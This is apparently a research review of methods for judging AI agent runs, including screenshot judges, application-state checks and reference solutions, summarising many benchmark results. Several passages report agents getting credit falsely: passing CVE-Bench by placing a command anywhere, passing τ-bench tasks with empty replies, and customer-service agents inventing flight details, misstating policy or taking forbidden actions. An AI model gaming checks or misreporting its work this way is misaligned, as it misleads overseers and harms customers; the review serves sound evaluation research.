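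A model then looks at each of these screenshots and writes down what it shows about the criterion. The verifier uses these notes to score the rubric again, and if a screenshot contradicts the agent's text, the screenshot takes precedence. In this run, the agent lost a point because it wrote the name "Cardon" as "Caron".

The verifier also has rules for claims that no screenshot confirms. It accepts an agent's report that a business has no online booking if none of the business's pages shows any. But it fails an agent that names the top team in ice hockey's Western Conference after checking only one of the conference's two divisions.

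Finally, the verifier looks for unwanted side effects, such as an extra item in the cart, then gives a pass or fail for the outcome and a process score for how well the agent worked. An agent that runs into a login wall can therefore get full marks for process and still fail on outcome. A typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria needed 65 model calls.

The design addresses both causes of false credit. Searching the whole run makes it less likely that the deciding screenshot is missing, and asking about one criterion at a time makes the model less likely to overlook what the screenshot shows.

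### Agreement with people

Rosset and colleagues tested the three judges on two sets of runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft web agent. Microsoft's annotators labelled 140 runs, and annotators managed by Browserbase labelled another 106. The table gives the share of failed runs each judge passed and the share of successful runs it rejected. It also includes results for the Universal Verifier with older models, which were tested only on the first set.

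| Judge | Model | Microsoft set: failures passed | Microsoft set: successes rejected | Browserbase set: failures passed | Browserbase set: successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-4o | 36% | 12% | – | – |
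| Universal Verifier | o4-mini | 15% | 25% | – | – |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

With their original models, WebVoyager's judge passed at least 45% of the failed runs and WebJudge passed at least 22%, while the Universal Verifier passed 1% to 8%. The Universal Verifier's kappa with the human labels was 0.64 on the first set and 0.58 on the second, well above the other judges' kappas.

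The same team built the verifier and the benchmark, and neither set is an independent test of the verifier. The first author refined the verifier over 32 rounds of experiments, measuring progress on the 140 Microsoft runs, so the 1% was measured on data used to refine the verifier.

The labels in the Browserbase set are a problem because the verifier influenced them. The annotators first judged each run on their own, then read the verifier's verdict and reasoning and said whether they agreed. The comparison uses their second answers. They changed 34 judgments, 33 of them to match the verifier, and nearly all from success to failure. The published rates imply that they counted about 30 successes at first and about 17 afterwards.

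Some of these changes were clearly right. One task asked for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent set the filters correctly, and an annotator gave it credit for that, but a cheaper car was visible in the results. Still, labels that people revise after reading a judge's argument can't serve as an independent test of that judge. They also put the other two judges at a disadvantage, since nobody read their arguments.

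The Universal Verifier is best described as a strict judge. Against the annotators' first labels, it passed only 5% of failures, so its low false positive rate holds up, but it rejected 62% of successes, compared with 35% in the same analysis with the revised labels. Rosset and colleagues write that it agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. On the first labels, this is true of raw agreement (about 79% in both cases) but not of kappa, which was 0.39 between the verifier and the annotators and 0.57 between annotators.

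Replacing another judge with the Universal Verifier can lower measured success rates considerably, because it is strict. On the WebVoyager benchmark, an agent built on GPT-5 had a success rate of 91% under the original judge and 71% under the Universal Verifier. For Fara-7B, the figures were 75% and 38%. The true rates probably lie in between, since the original judge passes many failures and the verifier rejects many successes.

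### The method or the model?

Part of the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its newer model. When Rosset and colleagues ran WebVoyager's judge on GPT-5.2, it passed 10% of the failed runs in the Microsoft set, down from 45%. But it also rejected 44% of the successful runs, up from 24%, so its kappa rose only from 0.31 to 0.43. WebJudge became so strict with GPT-5.2 that its kappa fell. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier's gains come from its architecture, not its model.

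The table supports this for overall accuracy. On the Microsoft set, the verifier made fewer errors of both kinds with each of the three models than the older judges did with the same model. On the Browserbase set, where all three judges ran on GPT-5.2, it rejected more successful runs than either older judge but passed far fewer failed ones, and it judged 88% of the runs correctly, against 74% for each older judge. But the table does not support the conclusion for false credit alone, because the near-zero rate needs a strong model as well as the method. With GPT-4o, the full method still passed 36% of failed runs, much closer to the 45% of WebVoyager's judge than to 1%.

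These results also don't show how much the choice of screenshots contributed, because the verifier has a rubric, the final answer and two rounds of scoring as well. Rosset and colleagues estimate that better rubrics alone accounted for about half of the improvement in kappa during development. Experiments that change little except the number of screenshots show its effect more clearly.

### From one screenshot to all of them

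In 2024, He and colleagues had GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, judge 300 short runs from the final answer and a varying number of screenshots.

| Screenshots | Runs passed | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Last one | 47.7% | 75.3% |
| Last two | 55.3% | 79.7% |
| Last three | 54.3% | 81.3% |
| All | 58.3% | 85.3% |

The extra screenshots brought ten points of agreement, but they did not reduce false credit. Assuming that both columns describe the same 300 runs, as they appear to, the judge passed 32 more runs with all the screenshots than with one, and agreed with people on 30 more. So

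change in wrong passes + change in wrong rejections = −30
change in wrong passes − change in wrong rejections = +32

which gives one more wrong pass and 31 fewer wrong rejections. With only the last screenshot, the judge had been failing good runs whose evidence lay on earlier pages.

Results were similar with newer models on MobileJudgeBench, the set of 931 phone runs from *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*. A simple judge that read the list of actions was 2.4 to 7.0 points more accurate, depending on the model, when it could read up to 48 screenshots instead of only the final one. The gain was largest for GPT-5-mini, whose recall of successful runs rose from 82% to 95%. The precision and recall figures imply that GPT-5-mini wrongly passed about 14% of failed runs in both cases, and that the share for Gemini 3 Flash fell only from about 17% to 15%.

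The study's error analysis suggests why. In 12 of the 48 runs that at least four of five other judging methods got wrong with GPT-5-mini, the judges relied too heavily on the last screen and missed that the agent had completed the task earlier. For example, an agent might save the right setting and then go back to the home screen. Showing earlier screenshots corrects this kind of error, but it doesn't stop a judge from accepting a half-finished task.

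Most of the benefit came from the first few screenshots. GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 83.8% with one, 87.3% with three, 89.6% with eight and 90.8% with 48, although the image sizes also varied. When the researchers raised the limit to 192 and shrank the images to keep the total number of pixels the same, accuracy dropped to 86.7%. Only 12 of the 931 runs had more than 48 screenshots, so in nearly every case the judge was reading the same screenshots at a quarter of the size. The drop therefore shows that the judge needs legible images, and is almost no evidence about how many it should be given.

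More elaborate ways of choosing screenshots did not help on these runs. With a limit of eight screenshots, a program that favoured moments such as typing text or switching apps scored 89.3%, against 89.6% for evenly spaced screenshots. WebJudge, adapted for phones and running on GPT-5-mini, scored 87.6% and used about 20 times as much text and image data as the simple judge did with 48 screenshots. However, most of the phone runs were short, and careful selection is more useful when there are a hundred screenshots to choose from.

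### When extra screenshots hurt

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAgent*, who needed a judge to train a computer-use agent, compared the last screenshot with the full series. They illustrate the case for the full series with a flight to London. A closing page that says the booking succeeded doesn't show whether the agent chose the right date. The table gives each judge's precision:

| Judge | AgentRewardBench: last screenshot | AgentRewardBench: all | OSWorld: last screenshot | OSWorld: all |
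|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68% | 72% | 46% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65% | 26% | 42% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64% | 25% | 37% | 20% |

With GPT-4o as the judge, adding earlier screenshots seemed to reduce false passes, especially on OSWorld's desktop tasks. The runs it rejected there were also more likely to be real failures, so it was not just rejecting more runs.

The two Qwen models did very badly with the same screenshots. By Rosset and colleagues' count, 27% of the runs in AgentRewardBench succeeded, so a judge that passed runs at random would have about the same precision as Qwen did with the full series. The *SEAgent* team suspects that the models had too little training on long series of high-resolution screenshots, which also nearly filled their context windows. Results on MobileJudgeBench fit this explanation. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 85.7% there with up to 48 reduced screenshots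 and 84.0% with three at full size, so it could handle many images if they were small. After the *SEAgent* team trained the 7B model on 860 judgments by GPT-4o, its precision with all the screenshots rose to 72% on AgentRewardBench and 74% on OSWorld.

Extra screenshots could cause problems through their content as well as the amount of input they add. Wan and colleagues, who developed SeekJudge, selected 123 runs that could each be judged from a single screenshot, and always included that screenshot. They then added either other screenshots from the same run or noise images that took up the same amount of input. The judge was CUAJudge, an existing method, running on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL.

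As Wan and colleagues added real screenshots, the judge's F1 fell from 68 to 61. Noise images made the input just as long but did not lower F1, so the content of the added screenshots must have distracted the judge. The judge also became more lenient, with precision falling from 56% to 45% and recall rising slightly. The deciding evidence was always in the input, but the judge gave it less weight as more screenshots were added. Wan and colleagues tested only one small model this way, and a stronger one might do better.

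SeekJudge tries to avoid the problem by having one model turn the run into a written timeline. Another model reads the timeline and asks a specific question about one screenshot at a time, for up to eight rounds. With strong models, these questions raised F1 for whole runs only from 72.6 to 74.9, but raised F1 for finding the wrong steps within a run from 38.7 to 45.7. The timeline alone therefore seems to be enough for many verdicts on whole runs.

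### Why the number matters in some tests and not in others

These results seem to conflict with OSReward, where accuracy showed no steady change between one and sixteen final screenshots. The accompanying text explains part of the difference. OSReward's judges read every thought and action in the run, so they could often infer what earlier screens had shown. WebVoyager's judge had no list of actions, and the screenshots made a difference of ten points.

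MobileJudgeBench tested this more directly. With three full-size screenshots and the list of actions, GPT-5-mini scored 87.3%. Adding the agent's reasoning and a text description of the screen raised the score to 90.1%, almost as high as with up to 48 screenshots and no such text. For this model, text could largely replace the missing screenshots. It can do this only where it is accurate, and the agent's reasoning is the part of the record most likely to contain a false claim.

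Which screenshots the judge gets also matters. OSReward's test added screenshots only from the end of the run. If the agent met a requirement at step 20 of 100, adding more screenshots from the end won't show it, but evenly spaced ones might.

Earlier screenshots may also affect accuracy in two opposite ways. In the tests on WebVoyager and MobileJudgeBench, they helped judges recognise real successes. In Wan and colleagues' test, they made a small judge more likely to pass failed runs. If both happen on the same benchmark, accuracy may hardly change even though many verdicts have changed.

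Tasks also differ in where the evidence of success appears. Some leave their result on the last screen, such as a saved form. Others ask for something the agent saw along the way, or set conditions that it met many pages earlier. Xue and colleagues compared WebVoyager's judge with an older one that reads only the last screenshot and the list of actions, both running on GPT-4o, and found that which one agreed more often with people depended on the agent. On runs by Agent-E, a web agent that works mostly from the text of the page, the last-screenshot judge agreed with people 85% of the time and WebVoyager's judge 75%. On runs by OpenAI's Operator, which often left more than 100 screenshots, the last-screenshot judge agreed 72% of the time and WebVoyager's 77%. WebJudge, which picks its screenshots from the whole run, reached 86% on Agent-E's runs and 82% on Operator's.

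## Checking application state that no screenshot shows

Searching a run for its most useful screenshots helps only if one of them shows the deciding fact. In health administration, a case can be spread over several tabs of a patient record, an insurer's website and a fax queue, and an agent may save one part and never open the rest. Abrich tested agents on HealthAdminBench, a set of simulated clerical tasks of this kind. The agents ran inside CommitJIT, a tool that checks what they save and then either accepts the run or stops it for a person to review.

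### What the visible screen leaves open

Let Y be 1 if the saved records meet the task's conditions and 0 if they don't. Let S be what is visible in the window, and O the screenshot of it. If the deciding fact lies off screen, then

I(Y; O | S) = 0

Here I stands for mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Among runs that end with the same things on screen, the screenshot gives no information about which ones succeeded. A judge that sees only O has to compute its verdict from O, and no computation can add information about Y that O lacks. Its verdict is therefore independent of success among these runs, so the probabilities multiply:

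P(judge passes, Y = 0 | S) = P(judge passes | S) × P(Y = 0 | S)

The left side is the share of these runs that the judge wrongly passes. It is zero only if the judge passes none of them or none of them failed. To do better, the judge needs another informative reading of the state, such as the reopened record. To remove all the errors, that reading must establish whether each run failed.

The proposition applies to each visible state separately, so if no failed run ends on a particular screen, a judge can safely accept every run that does. How much false credit screenshot judges give in practice depends on how often the screen doesn't show the fact that determines whether a run succeeded.

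In Abrich's desktop tests, a model with 4 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.523 when it looked at one screenshot from each of 120 OSWorld runs. Abrich takes this to confirm the proposition, but such a small model could also have overlooked things that were on the screen. Training it on the first and last screenshots together raised AUROC from 0.63 to 0.79 on 160 runs in four programs that were not in its training data. In the image editor GIMP, where the result is a picture, AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.91. So there was more useful information on the screen than the small model first used. Abrich attributes the remaining failures, roughly 45% of the total, to wrong files, mail folders or settings that could not be seen in the pixels.

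### From the same screen to the database

CommitJIT can check a save at four levels:

| Level | What the tool reads |
|---|---|
| Same screen | The page after the save: whether the form has closed, whether an error appeared, and whether the saved values or a confirmation number are visible |
| Reopened record | The record itself, which the tool finds again by its identifier, if necessary on another tab |
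| Separate session | The same record, read through a second, read-only browser session |
| Database or programming interface | The stored values, and the number of rows before and after the save |

Each level can catch an error that the previous one misses. A page can display a value that never reached the server, which reopening the record would reveal. A second session doesn't share the first one's temporary data, so it can reveal that a value existed only there. Counting rows can expose a duplicate that no list on the website shows.

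The higher levels aren't always available. Many business programs offer no direct access to their database, and reloading some forms submits them again. The tool therefore records the weakest level it used in each run, and it never labels a run "verified" based on pixels alone.

It also checks only the steps that change something, such as saving a form or sending a message. If a checker wrongly objects to 5% of good steps, independently each time, the chance that it stops a good run of 25 steps is

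1 − 0.95²⁵ ≈ 72%

With checks on only three saves, the chance of stopping a good run is about 14% if errors are independent. Real errors are not independent, but in the 120-run desktop test, a visual check at every step did stop all 63 good runs.

### What stricter checks cost

Abrich's main measure is the silent error rate, the share of all runs that are accepted although the task was not done correctly. This is false credit, but as a share of all runs, not of failed runs. The published percentages imply these counts for the health-administration tests:

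| Test | Correct, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Correct, stopped | Wrong, stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone, 24 runs | 7 | 17 | – | – |
| With one tab reloaded | 5 | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| Agent alone, 24 runs, second test | 10 | 14 | – | – |
| With records compared across tabs | 11 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Agent alone, 52 runs | 20 | 32 | – | – |
| With the strict rule | 6 | 1 | 17 | 28 |

Reloading one tab cut silent errors from 70.8% to 45.8%, but the tool also stopped 5 of the 10 runs in which the agent had done everything right. These tasks needed entries on several tabs, and the reloaded tab could not confirm them all. The tool stopped only 3 of the 14 failures. The rest of the drop came from the agent completing three more tasks than before, perhaps because the tool shows it which fields don't match and lets it try again, or perhaps by chance. The agent alone also completed three more tasks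 in the second test than in the first, so a difference of this size is weak evidence that the tool helped it complete more.

Once the tool compared records across tabs, it stopped only one good run, but it still accepted 10 of the 12 failed runs.

The strict rule treats anything the tool cannot confirm as not done. It cut silent errors from 61.5% to 1.9%, but correct, accepted completions also fell, from 38.5% to 11.5%. The tool stopped 45 of the 52 runs, including 17 of the 23 good ones, and a person has to review each run it stops. As Abrich points out, a tool that stopped every run would have no silent errors, so the 1.9% means little without the 11.5%. Of the 7 runs the tool accepted, 6 were correct, compared with 20 of 52 when the clinic relied on the agent's own report.

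In these comparisons, a run without a checker counts as accepted whenever the agent says it has finished. The drop from 61.5% therefore measures the improvement over trusting the agent's own claim. Abrich did not run a screenshot judge on these tasks, so the results don't show how many of the silent errors such a judge would have caught.

Reading the saved record also helps less when the tool hasn't been given rules for what the record should say. On all 135 HealthAdminBench tasks, without the clinic's written policies, silent errors fell only from 32.6% to 17.8%, and correct, accepted runs fell from 6.7% to 3.7%. With ten demonstrations of correct work on insurance appeals, silent errors in 50 new appeals fell from 62% to 2%, though correct, accepted runs fell from 38% to 20%. Clinical judgment was even harder to check. An earlier version of the tool accepted all 12 runs on a set of medical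 tasks, and the benchmark failed every one. The current version accepts none of them, because it can confirm that a doctor's note exists but not that the note is medically sound.

There may be no trade-off when the records are easy to read. On 16 tasks in the business program ERPNext, silent errors fell from five to zero and correct, accepted runs rose from 11 to 13, although the sample is too small to rule out chance.

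Abrich is the founder and chief executive of the company that develops CommitJIT and sells services based on it. The second version of the paper withdraws a result that had favoured the tool. The first version reported that when a crash interrupted a batch of work, agents without the tool saved a duplicate record in 21 of 32 runs, and agents with it in none. But the agents without the tool saw only the page's buttons, form fields and links, not its text, so they often could not see the record they had already saved. When Abrich repeated the test and gave every agent notes and the page text, none made a duplicate in 32 runs. The tool's remaining advantage was that it needed fewer model calls, 100 instead of 280.

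The rerun changed six things at once, so it can't show that the page text alone made the difference. Even so, the episode is a warning about comparisons of this kind, because the agent needed better access to information already on the page, and the first version credited the tool for supplying it. Abrich still sees a need for a lasting log of attempted saves, and for looking up records by their identifier, when a save takes effect late, when several agents work on the same job, or when no list or search shows the new record. Of these cases, the paper has tested only late saves, and only against agents that could not read the page text.

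### How a program reads an application's state

On a desktop computer there is often no central database to query, and each program keeps its state in its own way. *OpenComputer* handles this with a separate checking module for each of its 33 applications. An AI agent writes the modules, which use three main routes:

- Saved files. The module opens the document or spreadsheet the agent saved and reads its contents and formatting.
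- Profile databases. Many programs store settings, history or bookmarks in small SQLite database files, which the module can query.
- Application interfaces. LibreOffice, for example, has an interface called UNO that lets another program ask what a particular cell contains, and browsers have a similar one for debugging.

Tasks have about seven such checks on average, and a run succeeds only if all of them pass. Before checking, the test system tries to save any open work in programs where this matters. An agent that forgot to save can still pass, which is lenient if the user wanted a saved file.

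In one comparison, state checks agreed with human reviewers on 113 of 120 runs, while an AI judge agreed with them on 95. The judge read the agent's reasoning and actions, picked the steps likely to contain evidence for each requirement, looked at the screenshots from those steps, and could ask for more. Some of the mistakes it missed were visible but tiny, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells. Others were in a collapsed panel or in terminal output that had scrolled away. State checks help with both kinds because they find hidden facts and don't overlook small ones.

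The comparison somewhat favours the checks, because the benchmark had already excluded tasks that a program could not fully verify. For example, a program can confirm that a diagram contains an arrow but may not be able to verify that the arrow visibly connects the right two boxes.

The checks also needed a lot of debugging. An AI evaluator disagreed with them on 159 of 450 trial runs, and the check was at fault in 76 of those cases. Automatic repairs fixed 68 of the 76. On the 120 runs, the checks agreed with people about 85% of the time before the repairs and 94% afterwards, compared with 79% for the AI judge. Much of the checks' lead over the judge therefore came from corrections that the AI evaluator had helped to find.

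### Checks that look in the wrong place

A check with full access to the application's state can still read a part of it that doesn't show whether the agent succeeded. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found an example in CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites. In one attack, the agent makes a database pause and infers secrets from the delay. The benchmark looked for the pause command in the database's log. But the log showed only that the command had arrived, not that it had run, so an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in its request. This inflated measured performance by 32.5%.

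The risk is greater when a model writes the check without having seen the application. Suppose the task is to save a note. The instruction doesn't say where the app stores notes, so the model has to guess. If it guesses a folder the app doesn't use, the check finds nothing and fails a good run. The check may also pass a bad run if it finds a similar note that was there before the agent started.

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of judging runs in live environments, all using the same model, Gemini 3 Flash. A vision judge saw the instruction and the final screenshot. A script generator wrote one program per task from the instruction and general information about the device. The third, VeriCUA itself, first looked through the application's folders and databases, then listed the requirements and wrote checks for them.

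| Environment | Failures passed: vision judge | Failures passed: generated script | Failures passed: VeriCUA | Successes passed: vision judge | Successes passed: generated script | Successes passed: VeriCUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 69.7% | 84.8% | 87.9% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 75.0% | 78.1% | 71.3% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 60.0% | 72.5% | 60.0% |

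The generated scripts could read the device's full state, yet they passed nearly as many failed runs as a judge with one screenshot, though they recognised more of the successes. VeriCUA cut the false positive rate by about half or more in each environment. On ScienceBoard it recognised as many successes as the vision judge, so its lower false positive rate there didn't come from simply being stricter.

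In one phone task, the user asked for one video and the agent recorded three. The vision judge and the script both passed the run, while VeriCUA counted the new clips in the phone's media store. In another task, the agent had to queue songs in a certain order. The app's playback database showed that it had succeeded, but the vision judge and the script both marked the run as a failure.

The methods differ in more than whether they inspect the application first. VeriCUA also had a record of the app's storage from before the run, tried to check each requirement in two places, and could decline to decide. It declined in 18% to 30% of runs, which the table counts as failures. On the phone tasks, it used more than twice as much text per run as the script generator.

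In a further test on the phone tasks, VeriCUA wrongly passed three failed runs when it could inspect only the screen, the same number as when it had access to files and databases. But it reached a decision in only 45% of runs with the screen alone, compared with 82% with that access. Because VeriCUA is allowed to abstain, reading the stored state mainly let it answer correctly in runs where it would otherwise have abstained.

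The correct answers in the table come from the benchmarks' own state checks, which also make mistakes. Sun, Yu and colleagues estimate that about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 wrong passes on OSWorld were successful runs that the official check had marked as failures. Removing those would lower VeriCUA's wrong-pass rate on OSWorld from 13.9% to about 5%. The other two methods would probably improve too, but the paper does not give their corrected rates.

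*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models as judges with and without tools for searching the web or inspecting a rebuilt copy of the environment. With tools, average F1 rose from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5-mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. This put DeepSeek-V3.2 ahead of the best judge without tools, Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 75.1.

### Correct end states reached the wrong way

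Even a perfect reading of the final state doesn't show how the agent reached it. In τ-bench, looking up a customer's eligibility doesn't change the database, so an agent that skips this step can leave the same records as one that doesn't. The database also doesn't record false statements the agent makes to the customer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore overstates what τ-bench's database check covers when it describes the check as capturing whether the agent "executed the correct sequence of actions".

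To measure how often this matters, Cao and colleagues ran three agents four times on each airline and retail task in τ-bench, then had GPT-5 review the full transcripts alongside the company's policy and the task's answer key. A success still counted only if the agent had followed the policy, described it correctly, reported data accurately, done what it said it did, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions.

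| Agent | Retail: official success | Retail: success without violations | Airline: official success | Airline: success without violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the recorded successes involved at least one violation. Mistral's agent beat Kimi's on the official retail score but ranked below it once violations were counted.

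Many of these violations were in what the agents said. Mistral's agent made up flight details and miscalculated refunds. In the airline tasks, nearly half of the violations by Kimi's agent misstated the airline's policy. GPT-5's most common violation, at 35%, was taking actions the policy did not allow. The 27% to 78% is therefore not the share of successes in which an agent took a forbidden action. The method also gives a minor misstatement the same weight as an unauthorised payment, a limitation Cao and colleagues acknowledge.

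The count depends on an AI judge, and one of the agents was built on the same model as the judge. Cao and colleagues examined all 131 flagged airline successes by hand and confirmed 94% to 95% of them, which is good evidence that most of the flagged violations were real. But they were checking faults the judge had already pointed out and did not review the unflagged successes in the same way, so the true share could be higher. Whether an agent followed a policy can also be a matter of opinion, as the disagreements between Im's two annotators showed.

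A few of the successes were accidental. The simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could carry it out. If the action was wrong, the database stayed correct and the run passed.

### Passing by doing nothing

An agent can pass some τ-bench tasks without doing anything. In 38% of the original airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks, the customer asks for something the rules don't allow, such as a change to a ticket that can't be changed, so the correct final database is the same as the initial one. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent that returns only empty messages passes all of these tasks. It would score 38% on the airline tasks, higher than an agent built on GPT-4o, which scores 35%.

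For these tasks, the state check lacks the evidence it needs, as does a judge with one screenshot. An agent that reads the rules and politely refuses leaves the database in the same state as one that never replies, so the check must give both the same verdict. Even a quick look at the transcript would distinguish the two, but a more thorough search of the database would not, because the difference is in the conversation.

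Zhu and colleagues recommend three rules for checks that compare states. The check should accept every end state that a successful run could produce. It should also cover parts of the environment that the agent had no reason to modify, to catch unwanted changes. The target state should be complex enough that an agent is unlikely to reach it through trivial or random changes. The third rule is hard to satisfy when the right action is to change nothing, but such tasks should still be included because agents need to refuse when appropriate.

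A better option is to check the reply as well. τ-bench already looks for required information in the agent's messages, but this doesn't help on tasks that don't require any. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of business workflows, adds requirements for the final response to some of its database checks. Its reviewers also ask whether each case's check rejects missing, wrong and extra changes. For a refusal, the check could require the agent to tell the customer that the ticket can't be changed and give the correct reason. An empty message would then fail even though the database is correct.

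## Giving the judge a reference solution or a hidden specification

A state check works because its author decided beforehand what a correct run should leave behind. Developers can give a judge the same kind of knowledge by showing it a privileged reference, such as a correct solution or a list of success criteria. This should help a judge that can see everything the agent did but doesn't know what a correct result looks like. Advani's test gave only weak support for this, because a hidden specification slightly raised the scores of two of the three judges. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which the judge received the real fix for a software bug.

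### Tests for unfixed bugs

The agents had to write a regression test, a short program that fails while a bug is present and passes once it is fixed. Maintainers keep such tests to catch the bug if it comes back. Each agent got a copy of a project with an unfixed bug, the bug report, and five tools, one of which ran a draft test on the buggy code and returned the output. The agents never saw the fix. Three Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, produced 1,255 runs on 158 bugs in seven Python projects.

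The researchers ran each submitted test once on the buggy code. The result is the visible verdict, since a developer without a fix could get it too. They then ran the test three more times under conditions that neither the agent nor the judge knew about. A test met the sealed outcome if it failed on the bug, passed with the maintainers' fix, gave the same result when repeated, and still failed after an unrelated change to the project. The last condition excludes tests that start passing when almost anything in the code changes.

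| Stage | Runs remaining |
|---|---|
| All runs | 1,255 |
| Agent submitted a test | 1,140 |
| Test could run | 908 |
| Test failed on the buggy code | 722 |
| Test passed with the real fix | 213 |
| Same result on a repeat | 213 |
| Still failed after an unrelated change | 208 |

Only 16.6% of the runs met the sealed outcome. Accepting every test that failed on the buggy code would have given false credit to 514 runs, because most of these tests failed for a reason the fix does not address. For example, a test that expects the wrong value fails both before and after the fix.

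### Four views of the same runs

The main judge was a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters. It rated each run from 1 to 5 on grounding, reproduction, attribution, specificity and recovery, and the average was its score. The prompt asked about the quality of the work and never asked the judge to predict an outcome. Yan and colleagues showed the judge every run in four ways:

| View | AUROC for the sealed outcome | Change (95% interval) |
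|---|---|---|
| The run alone | 0.728 | – |
| Plus the real fix | 0.744 | +0.016 (−0.012 to +0.043) |
| Minus all tool outputs | 0.718 | −0.010 (−0.070 to +0.050) |
| Plus the visible verdict | 0.831 | +0.103 (+0.061 to +0.149) |

Only the visible verdict clearly changed how well the judge ranked the runs. It is a strong clue even without a judge. Suppose a rule gives 1 to every test that ran and failed on the buggy code, and 0 to all other runs. Each of the 208 good runs then outranks 533 of the 1,047 bad ones and ties with the remaining 514:

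AUROC = (533 + ½ × 514) / 1,047 ≈ 0.755

This rule does slightly better than the judge did after reading the whole run. But the judge often had the same information, because when an agent ran its final test before submitting it, the output appeared in the transcript. The gain of 0.103 therefore probably comes partly from new evidence and partly from stating plainly the evidence that the judge already had but underweighted.

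Yan and colleagues treat the gain as inflation, because a team that runs the submitted test already knows the verdict. To measure what the judge adds for such a team, they fitted a statistical model that predicts the sealed outcome from the verdict and the cost of the run, and tested it on projects left out of the training data. Adding the judge's score raised the model's AUROC by 0.050 when the judge had not been told the verdict and by 0.056 when it had. Telling the judge the verdict therefore adds almost nothing for a team that can combine the verdict and the score itself, though it does help someone who relies on the judge's score alone.

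Four smaller or weaker versions of the judge, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, added at most 0.023 to the same model's AUROC, which could be chance. Adding eight simple counts, such as the number of files read and tests run, raised the AUROC only from 0.826 to 0.827. The paper still concludes that these counts recover most of what the 32B judge adds, because the judge's score adds only 0.020 once the counts are in the model. The paper's figures don't support this. The judge's contribution shrank because adding the counts to the model that included the judge's score lowered the AUROC from 0.876 to 0.847, perhaps because the extra inputs fitted the training projects too closely.

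Hiding the tool outputs made no clear difference to the 32B judge. It could still assess the test by reading its code, which appears in the agent's actions. Yan and colleagues point out that it may also have been trusting the agent's account. The 14B judge lost 0.047 without the tool outputs, so the result may not hold for weaker judges.

### Why the fix made so little difference

Surprisingly, the fix did not help, even though the 208 good tests differ from the 514 that failed for the wrong reason mainly in whether they pass with the fix applied. The experiment doesn't establish why, but its design suggests several likely reasons.

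The researchers placed the fix before the same transcript and asked the judge the same questions about the quality of the work. None of the questions required the judge to compare the test with the fix, and its scores with and without the fix had a correlation of 0.87.

The judge also can't compare the agent's work directly with the fix, because the agent wrote a test and the fix is a change to the program. To use the fix, the judge has to work out what the changed program would do and whether the test would then pass. The 32B judge ran with its reasoning mode off and could write at most 400 tokens (roughly 300 words), most of which went on the ratings. Reasoning raised the 14B judge's AUROC on the plain runs from 0.665 to 0.700, but Yan and colleagues did not give the fix to a judge with reasoning on.

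All the judges were open models of 32 billion parameters or fewer, and only the largest received the fix. A frontier model that can trace code reliably might have gained much more. Even for the judge that received the fix, the interval allows a gain of up to 0.043, so the fix brought no large benefit but may have brought a small one.

### References with instructions for using them

The evidence on instructions is better, although it comes from judging single answers. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 11 open models choose the better of two answers to the same request. The pairs came from five datasets covering general instructions, conversation and summarisation, in which people had already marked the answer they preferred. GPT-4o, a stronger model than any of the judges, wrote a reference answer for each request.

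The researchers tried prompts from two earlier benchmarks, LLMBar and HREF, as well as their own. The earlier prompts supply the reference but give little guidance on how to use it. The new one instructs the judge to check facts against the reference, to compare how closely each answer matches it, and to mark down material that goes beyond it. These are the average accuracies, where guessing would score 50%:

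| Prompt | Without a reference | With a reference |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 72.3% | 74.0% |
| HREF | 72.5% | 74.8% |
| Shi and colleagues, with explicit guidance | 73.7% | 79.1% |

Supplying the reference alone raised scores by about two points, and supplying it with guidance raised them by more than five. When the judges wrote their own reference and used it with the LLMBar prompt, they scored 73.3%, close to the 74.0% they reached with GPT-4o's reference. So without guidance, the judges gained very little from the stronger model's better answer.

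The reference helped the weakest judges most. With the researchers' own prompts, it raised Mistral-7B from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama-3.1-70B went from 85.6% to 85.9% and Qwen-2.5-14B fell by about one percentage point. Small size alone is therefore less likely to explain the result of the regression-test experiment. A small judge can benefit from a reference of the same kind as the answer when the prompt specifies what to compare.

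But comparing two short answers with a third is much easier than comparing a run of many steps with a code change. The judge also had to choose between two answers, so it could be right just by picking the one closer to the reference. A judge of an agent run usually sees one run and has to decide whether it is good enough. Shi and colleagues report that references also help when the judge scores one answer at a time, but this result is also for answers rather than agent runs.

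### When the judge does not accept the reference

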